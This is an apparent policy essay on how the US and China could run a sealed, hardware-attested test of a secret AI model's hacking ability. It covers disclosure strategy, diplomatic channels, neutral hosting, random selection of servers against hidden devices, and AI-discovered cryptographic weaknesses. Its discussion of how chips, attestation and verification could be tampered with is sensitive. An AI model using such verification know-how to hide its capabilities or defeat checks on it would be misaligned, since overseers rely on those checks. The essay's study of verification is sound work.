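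A single exploit clearly belongs in the top left, since a software maker may be able to fix the flaw with a few lines of code. The general skill of finding exploits is harder to counter. A "yes" on the hacking test doesn't identify a vulnerable program, so the rival would have to strengthen all its networks, which could take years. The owner also keeps the skill when it loses one exploit. Answering would still weaken the owner's position somewhat, because a worried rival may install updates faster, use its own models to search its software for flaws, and disconnect its most sensitive systems. But an owner has much less to lose by answering this question than by proving that it can break into a named program.

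The sealed test would also make the claim believable. Green and Long suggest using deception to show what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them false details of the technology. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests a more straightforward approach, such as revealing that a missile can hit ships at a certain range while withholding its technical data. With the sealed test, a state could prove what its hacking model can do while keeping the technical details secret.

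Long argues that revealing a secret in a crisis may only delay a dispute, because the rival can fix its weaknesses and return to it two years later. He thinks revealing secrets is more useful in long peacetime competition. Secrecy can also keep a state's own officials from knowing what it has. Green and Long report that very few Americans routinely see the full range of their country's secret capabilities. A delegation could therefore sincerely offer a model for testing as its country's best without knowing that an agency has a better one.

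### What the American and Chinese governments can discuss

In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the dialogue had not begun by 3 September, that the governments had held no official talks on AI since May 2024, and that China had not published an agenda. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the aim as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, which falls far short of testing each other's models.

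Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that the two countries could check compliance with an AI treaty without giving up their secrets. He says software has an advantage over human inspectors because its designers can make it erase everything except the answer. Dong reaches a similar conclusion from the Chinese side. She thinks countries shouldn't wait for trust before cooperating, since Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without it. She would also test models' ability to write attack code.

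Dong and Harack differ more on who should design the tests. Dong complains that American institutions set the standards for American companies' models, and that access to those models depends on political alliances. She wants rivals to design the tests jointly. Harack stresses that the verifier may have to keep its test content secret. Both concerns can be met if the governments agree on the types of task, the budget and the scoring, and the verifier then writes the 40 tasks alone.

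In a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) are sceptical of anything resembling arms control. They want technical experts to exchange testing methods and safety measures without the two sides trading concessions. They contrast this with two bolder proposals. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, favours agreements that place some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, including some for AI-enabled cyber operations. Even the Brookings plan would allow a rehearsal of the sealed test with a public model and harmless tasks, since that would be an exchange of methods.

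The governments may also lack the right people for a more ambitious plan. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), from the Asia Society Center for China Analysis, finds that in both countries, the bodies that know how to test advanced models are not the ones with authority. The Center expects a mix of technical channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures to emerge over at least one to two years. Accounts of the 2024 talks in Geneva also suggest a staffing problem, but they differ on what it was. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political officials, while the Center blames a reliance on generalists.

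Hacking may be one of the hardest subjects to start with. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified American process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and according to the Asia Society analysis, even the thresholds could reveal information about American operations. An agreed pass mark of 20 out of 40 would disclose similar information. The same analysis suggests that nuclear, biological and chemical misuse could be an easier subject, because neither government wants such abilities to spread. Xiao is more hopeful about cyber risks from non-state actors, but both governments share that threat, while the hacking test concerns the threat each poses to the other.

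The two countries also have unequal reasons to want a test. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open source, so American agencies can download and test them without permission. China can't do the same with the leading American models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. A sealed test would give China an answer without access. American politicians might find that easier to accept, but the United States would probably want something in return. The most valuable offer China could make is a test of its unpublished models, including any that its government keeps secret.

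### Who would host the machine

Each state would prefer to keep its secrets on its own territory and in its own hardware. Harack thinks existing enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models, but writes that it "might be foolhardy" to rely on them against the United States or China. He proposes that the owner commit to its data at home, then bring it to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee for checking.

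A third country could provide the building, the electricity and the guards without learning either secret. Singapore is a plausible candidate, since its AI Safety Institute took part in the Gemini trial. But Coe and Vaynman warn that a third party helps only if both sides believe that it is impartial and that the other side can't infiltrate it, and the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections shows why a state might doubt this. The owner would also have to send its weights abroad, where they could be stolen if security failed. The US government would probably want to approve any such transfer, since in June 2026 it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models under its export rules. An owner might accept these risks for a commercial model that it was about to replace, but would be unlikely to accept them for its best secret model.

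Warhead researchers have partly solved the problem of whose equipment to use by having one side make it and the other choose from it at random. In one version of the bubble protocol, the host makes a batch of detectors, and the inspector selects some for the inspection and takes the rest home to check. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* reverses the roles, so that the inspector makes the detectors and the host takes some of them apart.

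For the hacking test, one state could supply 20 identical servers, and the other could pick one at random to use and dismantle the remaining 19. If a single server contained a hidden device, it would have a 5% chance of being used in the test. If several did, the inspectors would have a good chance of finding one. A random choice doesn't help if every chip has the same back door.

The simulated network needs its own server anyway, so the states could also divide the hardware, with the model on the owner's chips and the network on the verifier's. The owner would no longer have to trust a foreign chip with its weights, and the verifier would expose only the parts of the network that the model reached. But the verifier would still have to trust the owner's chips to run the committed model faithfully. Joint inspection of the room could rule out human help or a stronger model running elsewhere,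 but it could not rule out tampering inside the processor.

Companies have begun to build some of the equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), by amodo, describes the company's pilot system for re-running samples of a model's work on a rack of NVIDIA chips. Lucid Computing operates a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification systems and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in promoting the field, but published failures would especially help governments decide whether to trust such equipment.

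### A secret confirmed by allies

A discovery announced in December 2026 shows how much credibility a secret can gain without public proof. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

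After a briefing from the United States, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, December 2026). Other countries and the public had to rely on the word of two companies and two closely allied governments.

Green and Long's theory fits this decision well. Two companies had found weaknesses independently, so others probably could too, and replacing cryptography across the internet takes a long time. Both facts favour disclosure. However, the companies wanted people to fix the problem, which is a different motive from deterrence. The warning also reached rival states, which made the discovery less valuable to any American agency that might have wanted to exploit it.

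A technical proof would have added little for Britain, which had already satisfied itself that the discovery was valid. It would have added somewhat more for other allies and for businesses that must decide how much to spend on new cryptography, but they had other evidence. In the joint statement, both companies brought their own switch to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027. The Record reported that on 2 December the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up theirs. Because switching is expensive, these steps are more convincing than an announcement alone.

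China and Russia would have gained the most from a proof. They have little reason to trust American or British agencies, and could suspect them of trying to rush them into a costly change or make them doubt sound systems. In the simplest proof, a sceptic would set a challenge, such as an encrypted message, for the companies to solve. But this works only if the weakness already allows a practical attack, and it would reveal which algorithm to study.

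A zero-knowledge proof could in principle reveal less, for example by showing that at least one of ten listed algorithms is weaker than experts had believed. The companies could also have published a cryptographic commitment to their findings. This alone would have convinced nobody, but if the companies later released the details, anyone could have checked what they knew when they made the announcement.

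The US government presumably knows which algorithms are weak and China may not, because the companies told the US first. In a sealed test between the two countries, China would therefore have to worry that the US could break the encryption around its tasks or the signature on the answer. The two states could encrypt everything twice and sign the answer twice, with each state choosing one of the methods, so that an attacker would have to break both. But the attestation depends on the signature method that the manufacturer built into the chip, and the states can't easily replace that method.
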